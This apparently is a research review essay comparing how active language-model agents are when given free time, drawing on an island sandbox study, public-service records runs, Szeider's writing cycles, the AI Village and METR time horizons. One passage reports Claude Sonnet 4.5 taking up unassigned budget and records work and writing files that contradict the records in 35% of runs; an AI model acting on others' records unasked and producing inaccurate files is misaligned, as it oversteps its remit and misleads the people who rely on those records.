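*Is this machine playing?* gave coding agents a body on a small simulated island with no score or goal. The island has raised platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent reads a text list of every object's position, shape and colour instead of seeing images, and it acts through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The harness opens each session with just the word "Begin" and prompts the agent to continue whenever it stops. Every hour the harness clears the conversation and resets the island, so only the agent's own files carry over.

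Thirteen agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for thirty hours each. They stacked towers, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground and improvised sports, such as basketball with the ring as a hoop. All thirteen started in the same place with the same prompts, but they soon began doing different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island, and four built a column of at least ten blocks. One never got onto a platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures, including an anchor and a sailboat.

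The researchers then compared Opus 4.7 with two smaller Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, running thirteen agents per model for ten hours each. They looked for four features that theorists associate with play: invented rules, returning to an activity in a new form, make-believe, and goals that the player sets and freely changes. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged the runs three at a time, one from each model, after the researchers removed the models' names and shuffled the order. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on all four features. For invented rules, moving a ball towards a target would score 0, and insisting on exactly three bounces before every attempt would score 50. An agent's total for a feature is the sum of its episodes' ratings.

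The totals rose from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and Opus's were about five times Haiku's on each feature. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, and the comparison is cleaner than theirs in some ways. All three models come from one developer and ran in the same harness with the same prompts. Anthropic also released Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2025, so the gap between those two can't be a matter of age. (Opus 4.7 came out in 2026, so age may contribute to its lead.)

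With thirteen runs per model, a fivefold difference is unlikely to be luck. But three models are weak evidence about models in general, because they would come out in this order one time in six even if activity had nothing to do with capability.

A total score five times as high also doesn't mean an agent was five times as active. The judge reported only episodes that scored at least 50 on one of the features, so ordinary walking and stacking added little or nothing. An agent with ten episodes rated 60 gets 600, and an agent with two such episodes gets 120, however busy it was between them. The judge's instructions also excluded anything with no observable result on the island. The totals therefore partly reflect skill at operating the body, since an agent that invented an elaborate ball game but couldn't work out how to pick up the ball would score nothing for it.

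The study also counted how many different activities each agent took up, using a fixed list that included stairs, bowling and spirals. The paper acknowledges that a fixed list limits how much variety the count can register. The researchers compiled the list from recordings of the agents, so if they relied mostly on Opus's runs, the list will cover Opus's activities better than another model's.

The pattern is much less clear outside the Claude family. Five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, again for thirty hours. Both groups did far fewer kinds of activity than the Opus agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent a larger share of their time editing their own files and resting than the Opus agents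 did.

GPT-5.5 is a strong model, given that its predecessor, GPT 5.4, shared the top score in Wang and colleagues' list. So two strong models can differ greatly in activity, and capability is unlikely to explain the difference. The software might explain it instead. Each model ran in its own developer's coding software (Claude Code, Codex or Kimi Code) with the default instructions, and an instruction in Codex to be economical could make a model less active.

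### An instruction to be curious

Each island agent had a persona file that described it as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring, and a system prompt that instructed it to embody that persona. To test how much of the activity came from this instruction, the researchers ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the persona file and cut the system prompt to a few lines about where the agent's files were and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so Opus does not seem to need the persona to fill thirty hours with varied projects.

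The test has limitations, however. With only five agents, it could reveal a large effect but easily miss a moderate one. The harness still asked the agents to carry on whenever they stopped. They also still had a memory file with headings for techniques, verified facts and untested hypotheses, which gave them a reason to look for hypotheses.

The larger gap for comparing models is that only Opus ran without the persona. Stronger models are generally better at following instructions, including instructions to play a role, so some of Opus's lead over Haiku could come from playing a curious character more convincingly. Running Haiku and Sonnet without the persona would show whether Opus still leads.

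### Reading without acting

Kozachek and Srivastava used four folders of public-service records, each modelled on a recurring job: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. They put unfinished work in every folder, such as reviews awaiting a decision, gaps in the data, and unfair allocations that can be found only by comparing files. Each of the ten models ran fifteen times in every folder under each of three open prompts, for a total of 1,800 open-ended runs. In another 600 runs, the researchers asked the models for a short summary of the files.

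The models produced something, either a file or a task they set themselves, in 18.7% of the open-ended runs and 86.0% of the runs where they were asked for a summary. Most of them could evidently write a file in this environment but usually didn't unless asked.

The researchers also sorted the open-ended runs by how they ended.

| Outcome | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|
| Idle: no file, and the run reached its turn or time limit | 80.3% |
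| Stopped after reading: no file, and the model ended the run | 2.7% |
| Boilerplate: only generic filler, such as a "hello world" file | 6.3% |
| Grounded: checkable content that agrees with the records | 9.3% |
| Contradicting: at least one claim that conflicts with the records | 1.4% |

"Idle" is a slightly misleading name, because the model wrote nothing in an idle run but kept going until the harness ended it, usually spending the time reading. The models opened the records in 96.9% of open-ended runs, and across all 2,400 runs they spent 27.3% of turns rereading files. Such a run would count as fully active under Wang and colleagues' count of turns, but as no activity under Kozachek and Srivastava's measure.

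Models also differed widely in how often they produced anything. The table gives the share of open-ended runs in which each one did, among the records and in the nearly empty folder.

| Model | Nearly empty folder | Public-service records |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 4.4% |
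| Mistral-Small-2603 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Kozachek and Srivastava write that capability rank does not predict these differences. They give no correlation with a benchmark score, but their table is consistent with the claim. The two most productive models are small, with eight billion parameters (the numbers set during training) each, while the much larger DeepSeek V3 ranks near the bottom.

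The ranking looks different when one asks what the models wrote. In 52% of its open-ended runs, Apertus wrote nothing but boilerplate. A typical Llama run spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders, and in between it created four empty folders and wrote the same filler file three times. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a grounded file in 37.2% of runs, more often than any other model, and a contradicting one in 13.3%. About half of its runs therefore ended with a file that had something to say about the records, compared with less than a third of Apertus's. (Half is more than Claude's production rate of 32.2% because that rate goes by the main label of each turn, and a model can write a file during a turn that has another label.)

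Claude Sonnet 4 is probably the strongest of the ten models, so counting only files with real content brings the study closer to Wang and colleagues' result. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, also fits the pattern. The researchers had to use it in place of Sonnet 4 for the later runs with a vague work instruction. It worked on some of the unfinished business in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for the other nine models. Under that prompt, only Sonnet 4.5 produced files that contradicted the records, in 35% of its runs, presumably in part because the others attempted so little. But it ran through Claude Code and the others did not, so the harness may have contributed to the gap.

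Below the Claude models, there is no sign that activity rises steadily with capability. GPT-4.1-mini, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever produced anything, but not simply because they overlooked the work. Under the open prompts, the nine models other than Claude mentioned at least one unfinished task in 72% of runs and worked on one in 4.3%. GPT-4.1-mini was among the models that mentioned such tasks most often and worked on them least often, and in 62% of its runs it said it needed an instruction. A model like this seems to be holding back rather than failing, which may well be the right thing to do in an office when the budget is someone else's.

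### Ten cycles of writing

Szeider gave six models even fewer tools. They could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly, but they could not browse the web or run code. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns.

In seven runs, the model set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 recalled what it knew about ant colonies, then devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent as well as an attractive one. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it worked through the code by hand and found four bugs. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the model philosophised about its own nature. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, applied to itself the puzzle of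 whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

The kind of activity depended closely on the model. GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro split their runs between philosophy and self-experiment, and xAI's Grok 4 had one run of each kind. Three runs per model is a very small sample, and the low temperature settings, from 0 to 0.2, should have made repeated runs more alike. But the settings can't fully explain the consistency within models, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of 0 and varied the most.

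The number of cycles was fixed, so the figures measure output, not persistence. The table gives averages per run. Tool calls are the sum of each model's memory operations and messages to the operator.

| Model | Token limit | Text written (characters) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,200 | 82,900 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,048 | 81,100 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2,048 | 70,600 | 37.0 |
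| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4,096 | 51,400 | 46.4 |
| o3 | 3,000 | 49,600 | 21.0 |
| Grok 4 | 2,500 | 44,800 | 18.0 |

Sonnet 4 wrote about 60% more text than Opus 4.1, the larger and more expensive model. Their different token limits make the two hard to compare, but the limits can't explain this result, because Opus's was more than three times Sonnet's. Opus did make about 19% more tool calls. GPT-5 wrote more text and made more tool calls than o3, an older OpenAI model.

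Wang and colleagues' results show a similar split, with capability more firmly linked to tool calls than to essay length. Szeider's figures are too few to confirm this, since they cover only two pairs of models from the same developers, with three runs each. But they give another reason to consider the two kinds of output separately. A long text can be a sign of verbosity, whereas a tool call is a step towards doing something, even if it's only saving a note.

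### Free weeks in the AI Village

Some longer-running projects also give models periods of free choice. The best known is the AI Village, in which agents have their own computers and memory files and share a group chat. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The organisers usually set a goal, but every few weeks they let the agents choose.

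AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that in one such week in August 2025, the most productive agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest model it mentions. That agent wrote a complete series of eight newsletter articles. The newer Claude Opus 4.1 spent much of the week documenting sudoku puzzles it believed were faulty. The agent running on o3 searched for a shared spreadsheet for days until the organisers told it that the spreadsheet had never existed. All of the agents kept busy, but those running on newer models did not get more done.

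This is weak evidence, because a model wrote the account and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. It also contains a contradiction. In it, Claude Opus 4 reaches the 512 tile in the puzzle game 2048 on the first day, then celebrates its first 128 tile, which is much easier to reach, at the end of the week.

The agents also received guidance on what to choose in the free weeks. In October 2025, AI Digest (2025) suggested that they avoid all picking the same goal. The December message from AI Digest (2025) asked them to choose something entirely new. The agents influence each other as well. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that during a week of playing games, agents announced which games they were beating and others switched to those games. When the organisers reran the exercise without the chat, each agent kept playing the game it had started with.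 So an agent in the Village may try many things because of the other agents.

Developers have published little about how much models do when left to choose their own activity. Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, report which tasks Claude chooses. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards describe these choices along five dimensions (helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, agency and urgency), none of which measures how much the model does. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, describes letting many copies of Claude hold open-ended conversations. These tended to turn to the models' own consciousness, as Opus 4.1's runs did in Szeider's experiment. This supports the idea that Claude models have favourite subjects, but it provides little evidence about persistence, because each model's reply prompts the other to continue.

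### Why the results differ

Across the studies, models differ a great deal from each other, and each model has fairly stable habits. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one prompt in one folder, the new ranking of the ten models by production correlated with the original at 0.85, even though one of the models had changed. The studies disagree on whether these differences follow capability, partly because they tested different ranges of models.

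Kozachek and Srivastava's ten models come mostly from the lower end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 is the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, which scored 37 on the Intelligence Index in Wang and colleagues' list, and several of the others are small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A narrow range weakens a correlation, because the differences in capability become small relative to everything else that varies. If a full set of models has a correlation of $r$, and a narrower set has the same underlying relation and the same scatter around the line, its expected correlation is

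$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread of scores in the narrower set divided by the spread in the full set. The scores of Wang and colleagues' twenty models have a standard deviation of about 15 points, and those of the ten weakest have one of about 7, so $u$ is 0.48. Their correlation of 0.66 between capability and turns would then shrink to 0.39. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so a study of this kind would detect the relation only about one time in five. A panel of ten weaker models that shows no relation is therefore quite compatible with a real one across the full range. The reverse problem affects the island study, whose three models differ widely in capability but are only three.

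The prompts also suggest different kinds of behavior. "You have some free time" suggests leisure, and the persona file on the island suggests adventure. A model could read "You have no assigned task", one of Kozachek and Srivastava's open prompts, as a hint to wait for a task.

Inactivity looks even more like waiting for instructions when models are placed among office records. They stated that they needed an instruction in about a third of the open-ended runs there, compared with 1.2% in the nearly empty folder. Yet the overall rate of production was about the same in both settings, at 18.7% and 16.0%, so the records can't be the main reason that so many runs produced nothing. Individual models changed much more than the average, and in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something three times as often with records, while Llama produced something less often. Results from an empty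 computer, like the one in Wang and colleagues' sessions, may therefore understate what some models would do with better material.

The harness matters at least as much. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, which often quit early in Wang and colleagues' sessions, almost always ran to the limit in Kozachek and Srivastava's harness. Under the vague work instruction, Llama ended 1.7% of its runs itself and DeepSeek V3 ended none. The correlation between capability and turns in Wang and colleagues' experiment depends on weak models having short sessions. It could disappear or even become negative in a harness where weak models rarely stop and a stronger one such as Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes finishes on turn nine.

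## Do stronger models do more because they can?

The simplest explanation for the link between capability and activity is that weak models can't keep a session going. All twenty models in Wang and colleagues' sessions might have been equally inclined to stay busy, with the weaker ones stopping sooner because something went wrong. This explains some of the short sessions well, but not why a model that can do more does more when no one has asked it to.

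### What a session demands

To act at all, a model has to produce a tool call that the harness can read. Kozachek and Srivastava's harness accepted seven actions, each written in JSON, a strict data format in which one missing bracket can make a call unreadable. When a command fails, the model has to work out the cause from the error message and try something else. It also has to keep track of what it has done, using a text that grows with every turn. And it has to think of a next step worth taking, which is harder in free time because it has no task to work from.

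A model that can't get past an error may quit early, but one that loses track of its earlier work may repeat it, which adds useless turns. A lack of ability therefore doesn't always shorten a session.

A small calculation shows how ability could produce the correlation. Suppose a share $f$ of a model's actions fail, and the model recovers from a share $r$ of those failures. The chance that it gets through $n$ turns without breaking down is

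$$(1 - f(1-r))^n$$

If 20% of a model's actions fail and it recovers from half of the failures, it breaks down on 10% of turns and has a 35% chance of getting through ten turns. If 5% of its actions fail and it recovers from 90% of the failures, the chance is 95%. A model that breaks down a tenth as often as that would reach 99.5%, a gain of only 4.5 points. So if ability were the whole explanation, the number of turns should rise steeply among weak models and then level off among strong ones. A single correlation across all twenty models can't distinguish that pattern from a steady rise.

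### When a skill is missing

A model can fail at the tool call itself, as Gemma-3-12B did on 54.7% of its turns in Kozachek and Srivastava's nearly empty folder. But among the public-service records, only 0.2% of all turns were invalid, far too few to explain why most runs there produced nothing.

The island experiment in *Is this machine playing?* shows the effect of missing knowledge. The thirteen main agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so they had the same benchmark scores and differed only in their experience and the notes they kept. The one that never got onto a platform had not recorded how to climb by combining a jump with a move. When the researchers later gave it an hour to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, the island's highest point, it still never got onto a platform, which suggests that it was unable to climb rather than uninterested.

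The same agent laid out a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, checking a list of its earlier figures to avoid repeating a shape. Lacking the skill seems to have changed what the agent did more than how much it did.

To test the role of knowledge directly, the researchers also erased every mention of one technique from an agent's notes, then compared the edited agent with the original over five one-hour runs on each of four goals. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but the erased technique, throwing the rock hard enough, creates more cubes. Without those notes, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals stayed the same.

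This is good causal evidence because the edit changed only one thing. However, the agents had assigned goals in these tests, so the result shows only that missing knowledge limits what an agent achieves. To learn whether it also makes an agent less active in its free time, the researchers would have to give the edited agents more free hours.

### Activity also builds ability

Activity can also increase ability. After the thirteen agents' thirty hours of free activity, the researchers compared them with thirteen newcomers that had the same model and tools but blank notes. Each agent had one hour per goal.

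| Measure | After 30 free hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 | more than half |
| Height of the tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

The model did not change, so the improvement must have come from the notes. Some of what the agents learned was new even to the island's designers. Several agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump travels much higher than one thrown from the ground. When the researchers erased this from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

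Experience could also make an agent worse. One agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this belief. Two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any newcomer's.

The comparison shows that thirty hours of experience helped, but not that the freedom to choose activities did, because no group spent the same time on assigned practice. Learning of this kind also cannot explain Wang and colleagues' correlation, because their models started every session on an empty computer and carried nothing over to the next. Such learning could matter a great deal for agents that keep notes for weeks, since an agent that does slightly more at the start may learn skills that let it do much more later.

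### How long models can keep working

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how far sustained work has become possible. In 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described agents as struggling less with the skills needed for single steps than with stringing many steps together. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

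$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles, which is only roughly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

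Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave figures of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), used a new set of tasks, some of them far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

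The exact lengths are uncertain, partly because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time holds up well but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons also seem to be much shorter on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

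A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. Even so, these figures make it unlikely that ability limits the strongest models in a session of ten turns. Opus 4.6, one of Wang and colleagues' twenty models, can often complete software work that takes an expert several hours, so drawing a fractal is well within its ability.

Strong models may be much better at carrying out a project than at thinking of one. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. Models have improved, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points to a likely reason for the gap: reinforcement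 learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, is easier to apply when a program can check the answer than when the task is, say, to choose a new research direction. Difficulty thinking of projects could be part of the reason so many strong models draw the Mandelbrot set.

### Ability that goes unused

Ability is a weaker explanation when models could act but don't. Gemma created nothing among the public-service records, even though almost all its tool calls there were valid. It also identified work to do, as it was one of the three models that most often mentioned unfinished tasks. In 57% of its runs, it wrote that it needed an instruction.

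GPT-4.1-mini is a clearer case, because it showed its ability in the same folders. When Kozachek and Srivastava assigned it a summary, it finished within a few turns. When they changed only the prompt, leaving it free to choose what to do, it typically spent all fifty turns among the records and almost never produced anything. Ability may still have played some part, since correcting a budget is harder than noticing that it's wrong. But a model that can spot a problem and write a summary can surely write a note about the problem.

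Capable agents also pause or stop when they could continue. One of the island agents reached the Spire, invented a form of basketball and, in its seventeenth hour, built a spiral galaxy out of blocks. It then wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge and answered each prompt to continue with a single dot. It built many more patterns in later hours, so it hadn't run out of skills or ideas. Claude Sonnet 4 also doesn't seem to have broken down when it decided to finish on turn nine, after reading every file once.

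The explanation also has a logical problem, because greater ability usually means fewer turns on a job with a definite end. In one example from Kozachek and Srivastava, DeepSeek V3 completed the assigned summary in three turns, while Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its summary for all fifty. METR notes that agents often finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. If stronger models differed only in ability, they might draw a fractal with a single script and stop.

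For greater ability to produce longer sessions, the model must also take on bigger projects or start another when it finishes. Ability makes this possible, but it doesn't explain why the model does it. (The better-rated agents in *DSArena* did make more tool calls on assigned problems. But a data analysis, like a free session, has no obvious end point, so those agents may also have been choosing to do more than they had to.)

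### When models favour what they do well

A model may prefer an activity because it is good at it, so ability and preference can both explain the same choice. The island agent that built the galaxy had earlier thrown its only ring into the sea by accident. It then wrote "Let me pivot to something achievable and meaningful" and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. If that remark reflects why the agent chose the project, it did so partly because it expected to succeed.

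Another memory edit supports the same conclusion. The agent that lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump took much longer to get a single block onto the Spire, but it got more objects up there in an hour than before. The researchers suggest that it fell back on placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable. If so, the original agent had kept using an impressive technique when a simpler one would have worked better.

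Training could create the same link on a larger scale. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and a model earns rewards mainly on tasks it can do. The same training can therefore make it better at programming and more inclined to program. When Wang and colleagues had models choose between professional tasks, the models favoured scientific and technical work and tended to avoid real estate and retail. Such a preference may come from competence, but it would still be a preference, because the models could have done the other tasks too.

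Competence can't explain every choice, though. The same models preferred explaining a concept to answering coding questions, despite their extensive training in coding. Stronger models were also more likely to choose the shorter of two lists to sort or convert into Roman numerals, although they are presumably better at both tasks than weaker models are. One possible reason is that these tasks have right answers and the models had to complete them without showing any working, so a longer list meant more chances to make a mistake. But weaker models make more mistakes and avoided the long lists less, so this explanation holds only if stronger models are better at anticipating their own errors.

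## Does training for reasoning and tool use explain the extra activity?

A model could also stay active out of habit. Developers now train models on long tasks with tools, and a model that has learned to keep working on those tasks may also keep working when it can choose its own activity. Unlike a preference for fractals or astronomy news, such a habit would lengthen any activity, even one the model wouldn't choose over another. Training can either produce or discourage this habit, and developers have published too little about the twenty models in Wang and colleagues' study to show which it did.

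### How training can teach a model to keep going

In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts the same task several times, and training makes the steps in its better attempts more likely. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, trained a small web-search agent with sixteen attempts per question. Their method compares each attempt with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

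Suppose a model tries sixteen times to fix a program. In four attempts it keeps correcting errors until the tests pass and gets a reward of 1. In the other twelve it gives up early and gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and $s$ is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for each long attempt and −0.58 for each short one. Training on these values makes the model more likely to continue after a failed test, whether or not it likes programming.

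In this example, extra steps don't reduce the reward. Tian, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained an agent to solve sets of sub-tasks with tools, in three runs that differed only in the reward. When the reward was the share of sub-tasks solved, so extra steps again didn't lower it, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. When the reward was the number of sub-tasks solved per tool call, turns fell sharply and training also collapsed. Using the harmonic mean of the two kept turns stable. Under this combined reward, an agent that solves all four of its sub-tasks gets a reward of 1 if it makes four calls and 0.5 if it makes twelve.

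Some developers reward tool calls directly. Nong and colleagues added a bonus of up to 15% to the reward for a correct or partly correct answer, reaching the maximum at thirty calls. When all sixteen attempts are correct, the bonus may be the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by $s$ magnifies that small difference. The number of calls the agent made rose during training, then levelled off.

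A habit learned in training can affect what a model does in its free time only if it persists after the reward for it stops. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model first earned rewards for using tools and then continued training without them. It still made three to five tool calls per problem, compared with about one for a model that had earned rewards only for accuracy. This is good evidence that a habit of using tools can persist, but solving a given problem is much closer to the model's training than choosing what to do on an empty computer.

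### Training can also teach a model to do less

Other training runs reduced activity. In *REDSearcher* (2026), reinforcement learning cut a search agent's average tool calls from 100.6 to 90.1 while its results improved. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), calls fell from about 0.63 per problem to between 0.10 and 0.12. The model in *CUA-Gym* (2026) learned to combine several actions in one turn, such as opening a menu and clicking an item, when it could predict the results. Its sessions became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance.

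Whether training increases or reduces tool use seems to depend on the design of the reward. When the model in *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it made more and more image searches, approaching four per attempt. When the reward also covered the information it gathered, it made about 0.5 per attempt. Some developers design rewards to limit the extra activity. *SearchArt* (2026), for example, describes a reward with a term that discourages overlong loops.

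Training with tools is therefore not enough to predict that newer models will do more when left to choose their own activity. Developers must also have rewarded persistence more than they penalised waste. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which made eleven of the twenty models, don't publish the rewards they use, and all three have a commercial interest in agents that finish jobs cheaply.

However, even a model that has learned to be efficient might keep working in a free session. Training on tasks with checkable results teaches it to stop when the task is done. If it has learned to stop only when a test passes, it may continue in a free session because there is no test to pass.

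### Wordiness and tool habits

Human ratings used in post-training could also lengthen output. People comparing two answers have tended to favour the longer one, so models trained on their ratings have learned to write more. LMArena adjusts its ratings for style partly because of this bias. If the bias mattered much in Wang and colleagues' data, length should be more closely related to the raw LMArena ratings than to the adjusted ones. It is, for both answers and free essays, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion with only twenty models. Raters who judge a single reply also have no reason to reward extra turns at a computer.

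Ordinary answers hardly get longer as capability rises, so a general tendency to write more can't explain the longer sessions. But this is hardly any evidence against a habit learned only while working with tools, because the questions called for one reply and no tools. Tool use can even increase while the amount of text falls. Nong and colleagues' agent learned to make more tool calls but ended up writing 38% less per question than the model they started from. After training, the smaller of Tian and colleagues' two models went from 2.5 to 3.2 steps per sub-task, while its text per sub-task fell from about 1,097 to 899 tokens. Their larger model took slightly fewer steps after training and wrote about the same amount.

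### What models write when given almost nothing

Training could also determine what models do when left to choose their own activity. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open models fragments such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark and let them continue for up to 4,096 tokens. The prompts omitted the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a user's message. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the sixteen, sorted the resulting 256,000 samples by subject, and two models outside the sixteen gave similar results on a subset.

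Each family of models tended to write about particular subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%, and much of it was advanced. Llama models wrote more literature, and DeepSeek models wrote more about religion. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's training included a lot of exam material. This seems likely, since it's hard to think of another reason for a model to write exams unprompted.

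Mathematics and programming were among the five most common subjects in every family, which supports the idea that the fractals in the free-time sessions come from common training material. But how often models wrote about a subject didn't closely match their skill at it. GPT-OSS models wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, for example, but aren't necessarily worse at legal tasks than the other models.

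Restoring the chat template changed the results. Given a fragment such as "Let's think step by step.", models often asked what the user wanted to think through. Many of Kozachek and Srivastava's models similarly wrote that they needed an instruction. When asked for a metaphor about time, fourteen models mostly called it a river or a weaver with the template, but without it they also called it a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The chat format and the training that goes with it may therefore partly explain why Wang and colleagues' free essays are similar in mood.

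The study provides little evidence about persistence, because it measured subject matter and not how long models chose to continue. All sixteen models had also been through post-training, so the study can't separate the influence of the original training text from that of later training. It does include both the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, and only the Thinking version is a reasoning model. Their mix of subjects had a similarity of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training for reasoning seems to have barely changed what this model wrote about, but it could still affect how much a model does.

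### Reasoning models in the twenty-model study

The more capable models in Wang and colleagues' list also tend to be the ones that reason. The six weakest models never reason, and the six strongest all do at least some of the time. Of the ten weakest, three always reason and seven never do. Of the ten strongest, six always reason, two have the adaptive setting and two never reason.

If we score each model 1 if it reasons always or adaptively and 0 if it never does, this score has a correlation of 0.55 with the Intelligence Index. That puts a limit on what reasoning could explain. If reasoning affected the number of turns and capability had no separate effect, the expected correlation between capability and turns would be

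$$r_{ct} = r_{cr} \times r_{rt}$$

where $c$ is capability, $r$ is reasoning and $t$ is turns. Since $r_{rt}$ can't exceed 1, the result can't exceed 0.55, and a more realistic $r_{rt}$ of 0.7 would give 0.39. The reported correlation is 0.66. The reasoning setting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the uncertainty around 0.66 is wide enough to include both lower figures.

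The reasoning setting is also a poor guide to how developers trained a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are labelled non-reasoning because the researchers ran them with reasoning off. All three are recent models built with agent work in mind, unlike Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same label. So a comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models would probably understate the effect of training with tools. Wang and colleagues analyse the two groups separately for choices between short and long jobs, but not for free-time activity.

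The groups also had different output limits. Reasoning models could produce 16,384 tokens, to leave room for the chain of thought, and the others 4,096. The researchers report that no reasoning model's output was cut off, but they don't say whether any of the others' were. If so, the limit would have shortened essays mostly from weaker models and strengthened the link with capability. The effect on essays is probably small, since 4,096 tokens is about 3,000 words. At the computer, the limit could have cut off a long program in the middle of a tool call. Anyone could check the released responses for outputs that stop at the limit.

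### Changing the effort of one model

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Changing it within one model avoids the differences in age, size and training that complicate comparisons between models. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this for eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same.

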